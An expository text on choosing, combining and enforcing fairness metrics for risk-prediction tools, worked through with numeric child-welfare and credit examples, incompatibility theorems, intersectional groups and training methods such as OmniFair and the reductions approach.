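Weights let people express how much they care about each metric. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders assign and negotiate weights for eight metrics and for accuracy. The metrics come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate, and whether to look at everyone or only at people who truly qualify.

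People may find it hard to put numbers on their values, so Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, infer the weights from repeated choices between two models. In simplified form, they assume that the person choosing wants to minimise

(1 − λ) × (weighted errors) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups),

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. Each choice narrows down the possible weights. The method can give different weights to different kinds of error and, with more than two groups, to different pairs of groups.

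Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a group of experts or a whole population could make the choices. But a group may not behave like one person with consistent weights. Suppose three people rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of weights can reproduce.

Weighted scores also let a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. Suppose two people care only about statistical parity for race and a third cares only about equal opportunity for race. Averaging their wishes gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. One model has gaps of 3 percentage points on statistical parity and 21 on equal opportunity, and another has gaps of 10 on both. Their scores, where lower is better, are

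2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 21 = 9 and 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 10 = 10.

The first model wins, even though the third person has good reason to object to it. An agency could instead choose the second model, because it is the least bad for whoever likes it least. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes both approaches in AI systems that draft statements for groups who disagree. Developers of an early system tried weighing everyone's preferences equally, and also tried considering only the most dissenting person's. The latter protects minorities better but gives one stubborn person a great deal of power.

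A priority order doesn't let metrics offset each other in this way. The first and third credit teams chose the same two metrics in opposite orders. The order matters only when a model can't satisfy both metrics, in which case the higher-ranked one takes priority. A strict order can be extreme, since it allows any loss on the second metric for a tiny gain on the first. Setting a disparity limit for the first metric largely solves this, because the agency can turn to the second once the model is within the limit.

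Negotiation could produce any of these arrangements, and it brings out reasons that a vote count doesn't record. It is probably most useful before a vote, when people can still discover that they share a principle or mean different things by "age". The second team's deadlock suggests that an agency should also agree in advance on what happens if negotiation fails.

### Who should have the last word

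The specification must be legal, whatever people vote for. Regulation B would bar a lender from adding points for one race, even if every applicant wanted it. But the law leaves many choices open. At least two participants in the study of self-written criteria wanted the credit model to ignore whether an applicant has a telephone, and a lender could legally adopt that rule.

Agency staff are better placed to answer some factual questions, such as how investigators fill in records or how many investigations the office can handle. They have a weaker claim to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to prevent one missed case. They don't bear the main harm of either error, and fear of blame for a child's death may push them towards flagging more families.

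The people affected have the strongest claim to make that judgement. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020) warns that even the groups most affected by a system may not want the strict fairness constraints that experts design for it. But affected people have conflicting interests. In child welfare, false alarms mainly harm families who pose little danger, while missed cases harm children, who rarely take part in consultations. If an agency let parents alone decide, it would hear much more about false alarms than about missed cases. It needs someone to speak for the children, such as adults who went through the system when they were young.

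A more basic objection is that popular support doesn't make a metric fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises experiments on public preferences for assuming that people judge fairness well enough to provide a "ground truth" for testing formulas. People may share the prejudices that the metrics are meant to detect, or prefer a metric because it protects their advantages. If most respondents think a racial gap in investigations is natural, they may prefer a metric that doesn't measure it.

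The objection is right about what surveys can prove. Saxena and colleagues claim only that public attitudes are useful in discussions between technologists and ethicists. Leaving the choice to developers doesn't avoid the problem, since they are a small group with their own prejudices. Majorities also don't always favour themselves. In the loan experiment, the participants who saw the applicants' race were mostly white, but they were more willing to give all the money to a far stronger applicant if that applicant was Black.

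Another reply is to count groups equally instead of individuals. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) reports large differences in fairness preferences by race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity among people who judged the moderation of online content. The researchers trained a separate model on each demographic group's judgements and gave the models equal weight. This worked better for people in different intersectional groups than one model that counted every judgement equally. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences in fairness preferences between demographic groups, but with samples of 100, they could only have detected large ones.

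Equal weighting can't make up for a poor sample. In the job-matching study, about 745 respondents were white and 26 were African American, so giving the two groups equal weight would make each African American respondent count as much as 29 white ones. A few unusual answers could then decide the result. It is better to recruit enough people from each group, as Haider and colleagues did with 108 white and 105 non-white participants. But an agency can balance its panel on only a few features, and it must choose them before anyone on the panel has said which features matter.

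## Checking whether different metrics for different features can hold together

Before building a tool, an agency should check that a useful tool could satisfy all its chosen fairness metrics at once. Two metrics often conflict when they apply to the same feature. Metrics on different features, such as statistical parity for race and equalized odds for age, conflict only to the extent that the features are correlated, for example because infants make up a larger share of one race's referrals than of another's.

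### Two metrics on the same feature

Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' flag rates equals (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their base rates, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Statistical parity requires this gap to be zero. If the base rates differ, that can happen only when TPR equals FPR. The tool then flags low-risk cases as often as high-risk ones, which is no better than choosing cases at random.

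Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use 8,000 imaginary mortgage applicants to examine whether the two metrics can hold together. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers do. If a bank's model approves 70% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, it satisfies equalized odds but not statistical parity, because it approves 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. If it approves 30% of good and bad payers alike, it satisfies both metrics but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them. A third model approves 70% of good payers and 30% of all applicants in each group. It satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity, but it approves 10% of the bad payers who are experienced workers and 26% of those who are young.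 Relaxing equalized odds to equal opportunity therefore removes the conflict by letting the false positive rates, the shares of bad payers approved, differ between groups.

Similar arithmetic shows whether the other pairs can hold together. For the table, we assume that the base rates are 40% in group X and 20% in group Y, and that the tool finds at least some high-risk cases.

| Metrics on one feature | Can both hold? |
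|---|---|
| Statistical parity and equalized odds | Only if the tool is no better than a lottery |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | Yes, but a tool that finds 80% of high-risk cases must flag at least 20% of low-risk cases in Y |
| Statistical parity and outcome test | Yes, but the true positive rate in X is half that in Y |
| Equalized odds and outcome test | Only if every flag is correct |
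| Equal opportunity and outcome test | Yes, but unless every flag is correct, the false positive rate in X is 2.7 times that in Y |

In the third row, both groups have the same flag rate and the same share of correct flags, so the tool finds the same number of high-risk cases per 100 referrals in each. X has twice as many high-risk cases, so the tool must miss at least half of X's. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that both conditions can be met, but that one group then has a very low true positive rate when base rates are far apart.

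The last two rows follow from an equation in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If b is a group's base rate and v is the share of its flags that are correct, then

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × TPR.

Her case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS passed the outcome test. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, a tool with the same v and TPR for both races must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

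*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores instead of flags. The three requirements are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for high-risk cases, and the same average score across groups for low-risk cases. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of the score versions of statistical parity, equalized odds and the outcome test. These versions are stricter than the ones in the table because a score has to satisfy the requirement at every level, not just at one cut-off.

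These theorems concern exact equality. Suppose two groups have base rates of 30% and 25%, and a tool finds 80% of high-risk cases and flags 10% of low-risk ones in both. It flags 31% of the first group and 27.5% of the second, and 77.4% and 72.7% of those flags are correct. It therefore passes statistical parity, equalized odds and the outcome test with a disparity limit of 5 percentage points. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that a small margin of error allows a large set of models to meet seemingly incompatible metrics, even when base rates differ moderately. This is consistent with the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, under which near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. With base rates of 40% and 20%, small disparity limits don't help much, since a tool that satisfies equalized odds can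 still have a gap of almost 23 percentage points in the share of its flags that are correct.

People who judge metrics one at a time can easily ask for an impossible combination. In Cheng and colleagues' interviews about child maltreatment, the totals imply that participants accepted both statistical parity and equalized odds for the same feature at least seven times. An agency could not satisfy both metrics exactly for any feature whose groups have different base rates.

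### Parity for race and equalized odds for age

Choosing a metric for each feature seems to avoid the problem, since each feature has only one metric. An agency can use statistical parity for race because it distrusts its records, and equalized odds for age because infants really are in more danger. The theorems don't rule this out, but they don't guarantee that both requirements can be met at once.

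Using one metric for every feature makes a conflict less likely. A perfect tool satisfies equalized odds for every feature at once, which is one reason Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, prefer that metric when the recorded outcomes are accurate. A tool that flags the same share of every combination of race and age satisfies statistical parity for both features. If an agency instead requires statistical parity for race and equalized odds for age, a perfect tool fails the parity requirement whenever base rates differ by race, so the agency must look for an imperfect tool that meets both requirements.

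Suppose an agency has 1,000 referrals, half for infants and half for adolescents. Half of the children are of race X, where 40% are at high risk, and half are of race Y, where 20% are. At first, each combination of race and age group has 250 cases.

| | High-risk cases flagged | Low-risk cases flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, X | 80 of 100 | 20 of 150 | 100 of 250 |
| Infants, Y | 45 of 50 | 55 of 200 | 100 of 250 |
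| Adolescents, X | 80 of 100 | 20 of 150 | 100 of 250 |
| Adolescents, Y | 45 of 50 | 55 of 200 | 100 of 250 |

The tool flags 40% of each race, so it satisfies statistical parity for race. In each age group it flags 125 of 150 high-risk cases (83.3%) and 75 of 350 low-risk cases (21.4%), so it satisfies equalized odds for age. But its error rates differ by race. It flags 80% of high-risk children in X and 90% in Y, and 13.3% of low-risk children in X and 27.5% in Y. The agency accepted this difference when it chose statistical parity for race. The difference doesn't make error rates differ by age, because infants and adolescents have the same mix of races.

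Now suppose 400 of the 500 infants are from X and 400 of the 500 adolescents are from Y. The base rate and the tool's error rates for each race are unchanged.

| | High-risk cases flagged | Low-risk cases flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, X | 128 of 160 | 32 of 240 | 160 of 400 |
| Infants, Y | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 40 of 100 |
| Adolescents, X | 32 of 40 | 8 of 60 | 40 of 100 |
| Adolescents, Y | 72 of 80 | 88 of 320 | 160 of 400 |

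The tool still flags 40% of each race. But it now flags 81.1% of high-risk infants and 86.7% of high-risk adolescents, along with 16.9% of low-risk infants and 25.3% of low-risk adolescents. It therefore fails equalized odds for age, although it treats an infant and an adolescent of the same race identically. The difference between the races produces a difference between the ages because most infants are from X.

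### Repairing the tool

The agency can meet both requirements again by changing how many cases the tool flags in each of the four groups. The table shows two ways to do it.

| | First repair: high-risk flagged | First repair: low-risk flagged | Second repair: high-risk flagged | Second repair: low-risk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, X | 128 of 160 (80%) | 24 of 240 (10%) | 124 of 160 (77.5%) | 40 of 240 (16.7%) |
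| Infants, Y | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Adolescents, X | 32 of 40 (80%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| Adolescents, Y | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70 of 320 (21.9%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 76 of 320 (23.8%) |

Both repairs flag 38% of each racial group. In each age group, both flag 80% of high-risk cases and 20% of low-risk ones. An audit that checks race for statistical parity and age for equalized odds would therefore find no gap in either repair.

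But the first repair flags half of the low-risk infants in Y and a tenth of those in X. A family with a low-risk infant is therefore five times as likely to face an unnecessary investigation in Y as in X, compared with about twice as likely before the repair.

The agency can't do much about this while it keeps the first repair's totals and finds 80% of high-risk cases in every group. The tool finds 160 high-risk children in X and 80 in Y. To flag 190 children of each race, it must therefore flag 30 low-risk children in X and 110 in Y. To reach a false positive rate of 20% at each age, it must flag 64 of the 320 low-risk infants and 76 of the 380 low-risk adolescents. Let a be the number of low-risk infants in X that it flags. The other three numbers follow:

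- infants in Y: 64 − a
- adolescents in X: 30 − a
- adolescents in Y: 46 + a

The number for adolescents in X can't be negative, so a is at most 30. The tool must then flag at least 34 of the 80 low-risk infants in Y, or 42.5%. Racial parity allows few false alarms in X, and most infants are from X. To bring the rate for all infants up to 20%, the tool has to flag a large share of the few low-risk infants in Y.

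The second repair lowers the figure to 30% by allowing unequal true positive rates within each age. It finds every high-risk infant in Y but misses 14 of the 40 high-risk adolescents in X, compared with 8 under the first repair. Both repairs satisfy the specification exactly, so it gives the agency no reason to prefer either. The choice between more false alarms for one group and more missed cases for another is a moral one, and a developer could easily make it without telling anyone.

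More overlap between race and age makes the problem worse. If 450 of the 500 infants were from X, the tool would have to flag at least 32 (80%) of the 40 low-risk infants in Y to keep the same rates. If 475 were from X, it would have to flag 31 low-risk infants in Y, which is impossible because there would be only 20. If all infants were from X and all adolescents from Y, race and age would divide the cases in the same way, so the agency would be asking for statistical parity and equalized odds on what is effectively one feature. Only a tool that flagged cases at random would satisfy both.

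A disparity limit could make the repair unnecessary. Before the repair, the gaps by age were 5.6 points in true positive rates and 8.4 points in false positive rates, so the tool would already have passed a 10-point limit. It flagged 27.5% of low-risk infants in Y at that stage, compared with 50% after the repair. Insisting on exact equality for age would have hurt the children whom the tool already wrongly flagged most often. In a case like this, a moderate gap on one feature is much better than exact equality that depends on a large gap between subgroups.

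The repairs could also make a tool fail the flip test for race, a problem that the error rates don't show. A tool could hardly flag 10% of low-risk infants in X and 50% of those in Y without using race, most simply by setting a different cut-off for each combination of race and age. Changing the race on an infant's record would then change some predictions. Using race this way may also be unlawful under Hellman's reading of US law. A developer might instead use features that stand in for race to produce a similar pattern that passes the flip test.

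An agency that has adopted unawareness for race as well as statistical parity should check early whether it can satisfy both. If the tool can't use race and the base rates differ, the agency may have to reach parity by dropping informative features or lowering accuracy for everyone.

### Which metric applies to infants of one race

The low-risk infants in Y are an intersectional group, and checks on single features can miss such groups even when every feature has the same metric. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier gives a positive label to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive label, so statistical parity holds for both features, yet the rate in each of the four combined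 groups is either 100% or 0%. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and found similar though less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

The flip test has a similar weakness. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) argues that a system can treat people alike when either of two protected features changes alone, but not when both change. This can happen if an auditor tests only the records on file. Suppose a tool flags a certain kind of case only if the child is an adolescent from Y, and the only case of that kind on file involves an infant from X. Changing just the age or just the race leaves the prediction the same, but changing both produces a flag.

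When every feature uses the same metric, there is at least an obvious remedy, which is to apply that metric to the combined groups too. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves that fairness across all combined groups also limits unfairness on each single feature, while the converse doesn't hold. However, *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that in practice a tool can treat most combined groups fairly and still fail on a single feature if some combinations are too rare to test. An auditor should therefore check both the combined groups and each single feature.

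When the agency uses different metrics for different features, no rule determines which one applies to infants in Y. The agency protects infants with equalized odds and members of Y with statistical parity, and infants in Y belong to both groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) forms a group for every combination of sensitive features and advises practitioners to choose metrics according to the problem. That advice doesn't settle which metric to use for infants in Y, because the agency has already followed it and chosen a different metric for each feature.

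Neither metric can fill the gap in the second set of referrals, because extending either one to all four combined groups brings back the conflict that choosing metrics by feature had avoided. If the agency requires statistical parity across the four groups, infants and adolescents will have the same flag rate, since each age group is made up of its members in X and Y. The tool would then have to satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds for age, and only a lottery could do that, because the base rates are 36% for infants and 24% for adolescents. If the agency instead requires equalized odds across the four groups, each race will have the same error rates. The tool would then have to satisfy both metrics for race, where the base rates are 40% and 20%, and again only a lottery could.

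In the first set of referrals, statistical parity held across all four groups because infants and adolescents had the same base rate. Equalized odds would not have held across them, even in that set. An agency can therefore extend one feature's metric to the combined groups only if the extended metric doesn't conflict with any other feature's metric.

Weaker requirements can still work. The first repair satisfies equal opportunity in all four groups, since it finds 80% of high-risk cases in each. But equal opportunity doesn't limit false alarms, which are the main problem with that repair. Setting the same minimum standard for every combined group, without requiring equality, is more promising. For example, the agency could require the tool to find at least 65% of high-risk cases and flag at most 30% of low-risk ones in each group. The second repair meets this standard, but the first does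 not. A stricter standard may be impossible to meet: with the same overall rates by race and age, no tool could find at least 70% of high-risk cases and keep false alarms to 30% in all four groups.

### Groups that are too small to check

A minimum standard for every combined group is hard to verify, because the number of groups grows much faster than the number of features. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from six features, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality or locality (twelve). Most agencies would have few or no cases in many of these groups.

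Kearns and colleagues deal with this by giving small groups less weight. For false positives, they multiply a group's gap from the overall rate by the share of all cases that are low-risk members of the group. In the first repair, the overall false positive rate is 20%. The 80 low-risk infants in Y are 8% of all cases and have a rate of 50%, which gives

0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024.

The 240 low-risk infants in X are 24% of all cases and have a rate of 10%, which gives

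0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024.

The measure therefore gives a 30-point disadvantage for the smaller group no more weight than a 10-point advantage for the larger one. With a limit of 0.025, the repair would pass. Kearns and colleagues need some weighting of this kind because rates in small groups are hard to estimate well. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for small groups, which often include those who have suffered discrimination. It also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on these groups, because the standard is stricter for groups that make up more of the data. The objection is strong in child welfare, where a rare combination of features may describe the families with the least power to complain.

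Their alternative is to test whether the tool performs well enough in every group, allowing for uncertainty. The result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the agency requires the tool to leave at least 70% of low-risk children unflagged in every group. For the 80 low-risk infants in Y, the first repair leaves 50% unflagged, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Even the top of that range, about 59%, is below 70%, so the tool fails whoever has the burden. If there were only eight such infants and the tool flagged four, the range would be about 21% to 79%. The tool would then pass if the auditor presumed it fair until the data showed otherwise, but fail if the auditor presumed it unfair. Presuming it unfair seems more appropriate for a tool that can lead to the removal of a child, but almost any tool would then fail on its rarest groups, and the agency would have to collect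 more data or merge some groups.

Another option is to estimate the gaps between combined groups from the gaps on single features. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) shows when this works for statistical parity, measured as a ratio. If the features are independent of one another, both in the population and among people with the same prediction, the largest ratio between combined groups is at most the product of the largest ratios for each feature. If a tool's largest ratio is 1.2 for race and 1.3 for age, its largest ratio between combined groups is then at most 1.56. The gerrymandering example fails the second condition because everyone Black with a positive label is a man, even though race and gender are independent in the population. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet the conditions, so they also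 derive looser bounds that depend on how closely the features are related. Their method uses the same metric for every feature, so an agency that measures only flag rates for race and only error rates for age lacks the numbers to use it.

### Checking a longer specification

For more than two features, an agency can do the same check with a computer. The unknowns are the share of high-risk cases and the share of low-risk cases that the tool flags in each combined group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that the usual measures of statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates are linear in these shares. Each requirement is therefore a linear equation, or an inequality if there is a disparity limit, and standard software can check whether any set of shares satisfies them all. The outcome test is harder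 because it divides by the number of flags. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) covers ratios of this kind and lets each sensitive feature have its own metric and limits.

A tool that flags every case, or none, is useless but satisfies any mixture of statistical parity and equalized odds. The agency should therefore also have the software require a minimum true positive rate and a maximum number of flags.

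Even then, the metrics can often hold together. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes statistical parity as one equation per group and equalized odds as two, although half of these are redundant when a feature has only two groups. In the race and age example, parity for race adds one independent equation and equalized odds for age adds two, while there are eight unknown shares. Equalized odds for ten features of two groups each adds 20 equations, but there are up to 2,048 unknowns. A long specification is therefore seldom strictly impossible. The greater danger is that the tool satisfies it with a pattern like the first repair, leaving large gaps in groups that nobody has asked about. The agency should have the software search for the solution that is best for the worst-off combined group, and check that group's error rates before accepting the specification.

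Adding metrics to the list won't eliminate the danger. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a tool can pass any finite list of criteria and some further criterion will still detect a difference. The theorem covers every difference between the groups' records, including ones that have no bearing on fairness, such as which group owns more telephones. It is still a good reason not to treat passing a list of criteria as proof that a tool is fair.

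The check also depends on the recorded base rate in each combined group, and the agency in this example chose parity for race because it doubts those records. It should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest base rates it finds believable. If the specification works only at the recorded rates, it is a poor basis for a tool.

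## Training a model on several features and metrics

A workable specification gives the share of cases a tool should flag in each combined group, but not which cases to flag. The developer still has to train a model to select them using only the information in the records. To help the model meet the chosen metrics, the developer can adjust the data before training, add constraints during training or change the cut-offs afterwards.

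### Adjusting the data or the cut-offs

Developers often adjust the data by giving some records more weight than others. Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 referrals, of which 40 in X and 20 in Y are high-risk. If risk were unrelated to group, each group would have 30 high-risk referrals. The developer can give each high-risk record a weight of 30/40 = 0.75 in X and 30/20 = 1.5 in Y. Low-risk records get weights of 70/60 ≈ 1.17 in X and 70/80 ≈ 0.88 in Y. Both groups then have a base rate of 30% in the weighted data, so a model trained on this data tends to flag the two groups at more similar rates.

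Reweighting the data before training helps with statistical parity. Equalized odds is harder, because it depends on errors that the model hasn't made yet. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier methods of this kind could handle only statistical parity. Repeating the adjustment for a second feature is also risky because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the weights for age can undo the weights for race.

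An agency can change the cut-offs without changing the model, as Oregon did for race and ethnicity. As with the repairs to the race and age example, mixing metrics would generally require a cut-off for each combination of groups, so the agency would have to know each family's race when it made the decision. Cut-offs also give limited control over equalized odds, because lowering one raises the true and false positive rates together. One method that Chen and colleagues tested addresses this by changing some predictions at random, with probabilities that bring the error rates closer together, but two families with identical records could then get different predictions.

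In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) correct the scores instead. They find each person's rank within their own group, then replace the person's score with the average of all the groups' scores at that rank. If the score at the 80th percentile is 14 for infants and 10 for adolescents, and the groups are the same size, everyone at the 80th percentile gets 12. The developer can set a separate tolerance for each feature, such as removing the whole gap for race but only half of it for age. When the correction is complete and covers the combined groups, the order in which the features are corrected makes no difference. The method works only for statistical parity, so the developer can't use it to apply a different metric to age.

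### One constraint for each feature and metric

OmniFair does accept different metrics for different features. The developer writes each requirement as a set of groups, a metric and a disparity limit. An agency that wants statistical parity for race and equal opportunity for age might enter:

| Groups | Metric | Disparity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Races X and Y | Flag rate | 5 points |
| Infants and adolescents | True positive rate | 5 points |

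Equalized odds for age would need a third row, for false positive rates.

The method relies on rewriting each metric as a sum over correct predictions. For a group of n cases,

flag rate = (high-risk cases flagged − low-risk cases not flagged + all low-risk cases) / n.

If a group has 100 cases, 60 of them low-risk, and the tool flags 32 high-risk cases and leaves 48 low-risk ones unflagged, this gives (32 − 48 + 60)/100 = 44%. Accuracy is also a sum over correct predictions, so the developer can add the gaps to it and maximise

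accuracy + λ₁ × (flag rate in Y − flag rate in X) + λ₂ × (true positive rate for infants − true positive rate for adolescents).

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each gap counts in training. The expression can be rearranged to give each record a single weight, so any training program that accepts weighted records can use it.

Consider again the 1,000 referrals in which 400 of the 500 infants are from X and 400 of the 500 adolescents are from Y. Suppose an ordinary model flags X much more often than Y and finds a smaller share of high-risk infants than of high-risk adolescents. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.018, the weights are:

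| | High-risk records | Low-risk records |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, X | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Infants, Y | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Adolescents, X | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| Adolescents, Y | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Each race has 500 records, so the race requirement moves every weight up or down by 0.1 × 1,000/500 = 0.2. The age requirement affects only high-risk records. It adds 0.018 × 1,000/180 = 0.1 to the weight of each of the 180 high-risk infants and subtracts 0.018 × 1,000/120 = 0.15 from the weight of each of the 120 high-risk adolescents. Missing a high-risk infant from Y therefore counts twice as much in training as missing a high-risk adolescent from X. This follows from combining parity for race with equal opportunity for age, though a panel that chose those metrics would not have asked for it.

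The developer doesn't have to guess the values of λ. OmniFair searches for them as follows:

1. Train a model with every λ at zero, and stop if all the gaps are within their limits.
2. Otherwise, pick the gap that is furthest over its limit.
3. Keep the other values fixed and double this λ until the gap is small enough. Then narrow down the smallest value that works, retraining the model at each step.
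4. Check all the gaps again and repeat, giving up after five rounds per constraint.

Fixing one gap can reopen another, and Zhang and colleagues can't prove that the search always succeeds. They report, however, that it found a solution more often than a grid search did. In one example, they required the flag rate for Black defendants to be within 3 points of the rates for both white and Hispanic defendants, and the search needed only two adjustments. With a single 3-point limit on statistical parity, the method reduced accuracy by 0.1% to 2.1% across four datasets and four types of model.

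OmniFair checks the limits on validation data, records set aside from training, so a model that meets them can still exceed them on new cases. When Zhang and colleagues made the validation set too small, the gap on fresh data exceeded the limit.

### Metrics that constraints cannot express

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* also turns fairness requirements into a series of weighted training problems. After each round, the method raises the penalty on the requirements that the model violates and trains another model. The software then picks one of these models at random for each prediction. The developer needs the protected features for training but not for later decisions, so the method avoids using a separate cut-off for each race. Fairlearn, an open-source package, includes the method. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the method can use any model that has the standard commands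 for training and predicting.

The two methods cover different metrics:

| Choice for a feature | OmniFair | Reductions approach |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional statistical parity | Yes, with a constraint for each value of the accepted factor | Yes, in the same way |
| Limit on the ratio of two flag rates | No | Yes |
| Outcome test | Approximately | No |
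| Calibration | No | No |
| Flip test or consistency | No | No |

The outcome test is hard to train for because it covers only the cases the model flags, and those change whenever the weights change. OmniFair therefore raises λ in tiny steps and uses the previous model's flags to estimate the next weights. The flip test and consistency compare individual records, which neither method does.

These gaps matter when specifications come from the people affected by a model. All three teams that negotiated over a credit model adopted the flip test. A developer could meet it by leaving the protected feature out of the inputs, and could use constraints for the team's other metrics. There is no similarly simple way to meet consistency, which one team also adopted.

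Neither method can rescue an impossible specification. OmniFair gives up, and the guarantees of the reductions approach no longer mean anything.

### Weighted objectives and the Pareto front

OmniFair's formula is a weighted objective. Like the weighted scores that can combine a panel's wishes, it turns several goals into one number. Suppose a developer has trained four models:

| Model | Wrong predictions | Gap in flag rates by race | Gap in true positive rates by age |
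|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12 points | 9 points |
| B | 21% | 5 points | 10 points |
| C | 22% | 5 points | 4 points |
| D | 23% | 6 points | 5 points |

A has the best total if each point of either gap counts a tenth as much as a point of error, and C does if it counts half as much. D never has the best total, because C is better in every column. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Showing an agency the front lets it see what it would give up for each improvement before it chooses weights.

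Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, developed a way to approximate the whole Pareto front. Their program starts with a few random models, takes small training steps from each, and discards any model that another one beats. On US census data, reaching almost complete statistical parity between men and women lowered accuracy by about 1.5%. When they added statistical parity for race, the two fairness goals did not conflict.

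They also combined statistical parity and equal opportunity for a single feature, race, using data on reoffending. The two goals were compatible at most levels of accuracy and conflicted slightly at a middle level. They did not apply different metrics to different features, which a feature-specific choice requires.

Their program couldn't minimise the gaps directly, so it used a smoother stand-in. In the reoffending data, the most accurate model wrongly labelled as future reoffenders 35% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 17.5% of white defendants who didn't. When the stand-in reached zero, the figures were still 28% and 23%, so a developer who checked only the stand-in would have thought the gap was gone.

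### How correcting one feature affects another

In the largest of these experiments, Chen and colleagues corrected models for one protected feature and checked how this affected another. Three of the five datasets concerned income, reoffending and loan default, and the other two concerned use of healthcare. Each had two protected features, sex plus either race or age. With four types of model and three metrics, this made 120 scenarios. Chen and colleagues ran each of 11 correction methods 20 times in every scenario.

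On average, fairness for the other feature got worse in 57.5% of scenarios, but a correction that changed it at random would make it worse about half the time. The other feature became significantly less fair, with a large effect, in 29.1% of scenarios on average, which is stronger evidence of harm.

"Large" here describes how consistently the gap grew, so some of the increases may have been small in points. If a developer compared every corrected run with every original run, the corrected run would have the wider gap in at least about 71% of the pairs, ignoring ties.

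The methods differed enormously:

| Method | Other feature got worse | With a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic records (Fair-SMOTE) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Changing uncertain predictions (ROC) | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Optimising fairness during training (META) | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting records | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Combining accurate and fair models (MAAT) | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Adjusting predictions for equalized odds (EOP) | 22.5% | 3.3% |

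Chen and colleagues explain the second row with an example. When the model is unsure, the method gives favourable predictions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. If white women and non-white men are both near the cut-off, correcting for sex gives white women favourable predictions and non-white men unfavourable ones, which widens the racial gap.

They also found that correcting for one feature did less harm to fairness for the other when the advantaged groups overlapped more, for example when white people in the data were more often men. Across the ten combinations of dataset and corrected feature, the correlation between overlap and harm was −0.64. But the protected features were almost unrelated in every dataset, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that overlap heavily. The two healthcare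 datasets had almost the same overlap, yet correcting for sex worsened fairness for race in 74.2% of scenarios in one and 48.5% in the other. Overlap evidently explains only part of the harm, and a developer can't use it to predict the harm without testing.

Correcting for both features together worked better with some methods than with others. Reweighting narrowed the largest gap between combined groups, such as white men and non-white women, in 90.0% of scenarios, and MAAT did so in 98.3%. The method that changes uncertain predictions did so in only 6.7%. Averaged over all methods, accuracy fell by 2.4% with two features and 2.1% with one. The F1 score, which balances finding cases against avoiding false alarms, fell by 1.7% with two features and 0.8% with one. The F1 comparison is more relevant to a tool that screens for a small number of children at high risk.

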